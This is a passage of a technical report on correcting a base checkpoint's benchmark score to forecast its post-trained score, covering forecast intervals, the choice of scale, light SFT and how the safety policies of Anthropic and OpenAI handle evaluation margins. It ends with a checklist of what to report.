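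Adding pairs narrows the interval quickly at first. With two pairs, t is 12.7, and the same spread would give an interval from 10% to nearly 100%. With ten pairs, t falls to 2.26. A very small s from three or four pairs is often due to chance, so the value used for s should never be lower than the sampling error of the gaps. The first example in this section has a spread of 0.06 logits, but with 1,000 items the sampling error of each gap would be about 0.11 logits.

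A simpler upper limit is the largest earlier gap, which doesn't require assuming that the gaps follow a normal distribution. If the new gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all the gaps, it will exceed the largest of m earlier ones with probability 1/(m + 1). The limit therefore holds 80% of the time with four earlier pairs, but needs nineteen to hold 95% of the time.

None of these intervals covers a wrong choice of scale, so the forecaster should repeat the forecast on a second one. These are the central forecasts from all four invented pairs at the start of this section:

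| New base score | Log-odds shift | Failure ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 79% | 84% |
| 75% | 94% | 89% | 109% |

At a base score of 50%, which is between the reference checkpoints' scores, all three forecasts are below the 90% threshold. At 75%, which is above the strongest reference checkpoint's score, the log-odds and failure-ratio forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The second scale should be one that did reasonably well in the hold-out comparison, so that a scale that failed badly there doesn't widen the range of forecasts a developer has to plan for.

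### When to post-train the checkpoint instead

Correcting a base model's score takes less compute than post-training the model, but it stops being worthwhile when the correction's error could change an expensive decision. This is clearest when the interval around the corrected score contains the decision threshold, or when two credible scales give corrected scores on opposite sides of it. More reference pairs might resolve the uncertainty, but each pair requires post-training an earlier checkpoint, so it is usually better to post-train the checkpoint in question.

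The same response is also appropriate when the base score is near chance, the post-training recipe is new, or earlier checkpoints had equal base scores but clearly different post-trained scores. This holds no matter how narrow the interval looks.

Light SFT takes less compute than full post-training and can sometimes replace it. As a check on its method, *No Second Run* reports giving the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B one pass through the paper's SFT data. The resulting model scored higher than the developer's own post-trained model on 10 of 13 benchmarks. This supports using light SFT as a stand-in for full post-training on those benchmarks, but the check covers only one model, and 6 billion tokens of SFT are unlikely to reproduce the effects of a long RL run.

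A light SFT also shrinks the part of the gap that the forecaster has to borrow. Take the example from the start of the report, with a reference pair of 10% and 40% and a new checkpoint at 30%. Suppose a light SFT takes the reference checkpoint to 30% and the new one to 55%. Only the step from 30% to 40% remains to be carried over:

| Scale | Forecast from the base scores | Forecast from the scores after light SFT |
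|---|---|---|
| Failure ratio | 53% | 61% |
| Accuracy difference | 60% | 65% |
| Log-odds shift | 72% | 66% |
| Success ratio | 120% | 73% |

The range of forecasts narrows from 67 points to 12. The choice of scale matters less because the forecaster has measured part of the correction and less of it remains.

### Margins in developers' safety policies

Developers face this problem when they decide how far below a dangerous level a model must score before they treat it as safe. Anthropic once expressed that margin in compute. Its first policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold buffer and specified 1% of compute for elicitation. It already required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute.

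The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the buffer and the 1% rule. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Evaluators would instead informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges, on the web page that tracks the policy, that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company had relied on observation and rough predictions, and it warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

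A buffer that is fixed in compute amounts to a different gain in accuracy from test to test. Take the slopes from the example above and a sixfold increase in compute. At 1.5 logits per tenfold increase, a score of 30% rises to 58%. At 0.75 logits, it rises to 43%.

Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* have no numerical margin. In May 2025, the policy allowed the company to deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months and calls for strong arguments that a model is safe. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Compute multiples now appear only in a footnote, which explains what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean. If a normal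 year brings a ninefold rise in effective compute, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold rise.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no numerical margin either, but it addresses the gap more directly. It treats any single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because elicitation methods keep improving. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. A group of senior staff then weighs all the evidence. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI will select a checkpoint to evaluate before training ends. The safeguards for "Critical" models also apply to models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. The framework doesn't specify how to make these forecasts.

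OpenAI applied these rules to its Astra model in 2026. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 25 days later, that the model did meet the threshold.

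A "cannot rule out" rule creates a margin by placing the burden of proof on the developer, and a forecast interval can quantify that margin. If the upper end of the interval is above the threshold, the developer can't rule out that post-training will take the model past it. How strict the rule is depends on the confidence level and on how fully the interval accounts for variation between checkpoints.

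OpenAI has also moved towards measuring before scaling up. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that its largest planned RL run was on hold while staff did smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and test safeguards. Smaller runs like these could also supply reference pairs. The company said it would revise its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. That documentation could naturally include a forecast of what the run will add.

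### What to report with a corrected score

- The uncorrected base score and the number of test items, with the prompt format and scoring rule.
- Every reference pair, as two accuracies, with the model and checkpoint it came from.
- The post-training recipe and amount behind each pair, and the inference budget for both scores.
- The chance level and ceiling, and how the forecaster estimated them.
- The scales considered, and whether the forecaster chose them before seeing the post-trained scores.
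- The hold-out errors for each scale, in accuracy points and with their signs.
- The forecast in accuracy, with an interval that includes variation between checkpoints.
- The forecast on a second scale.
- The threshold, and the result that would lead the developer to post-train the checkpoint instead.
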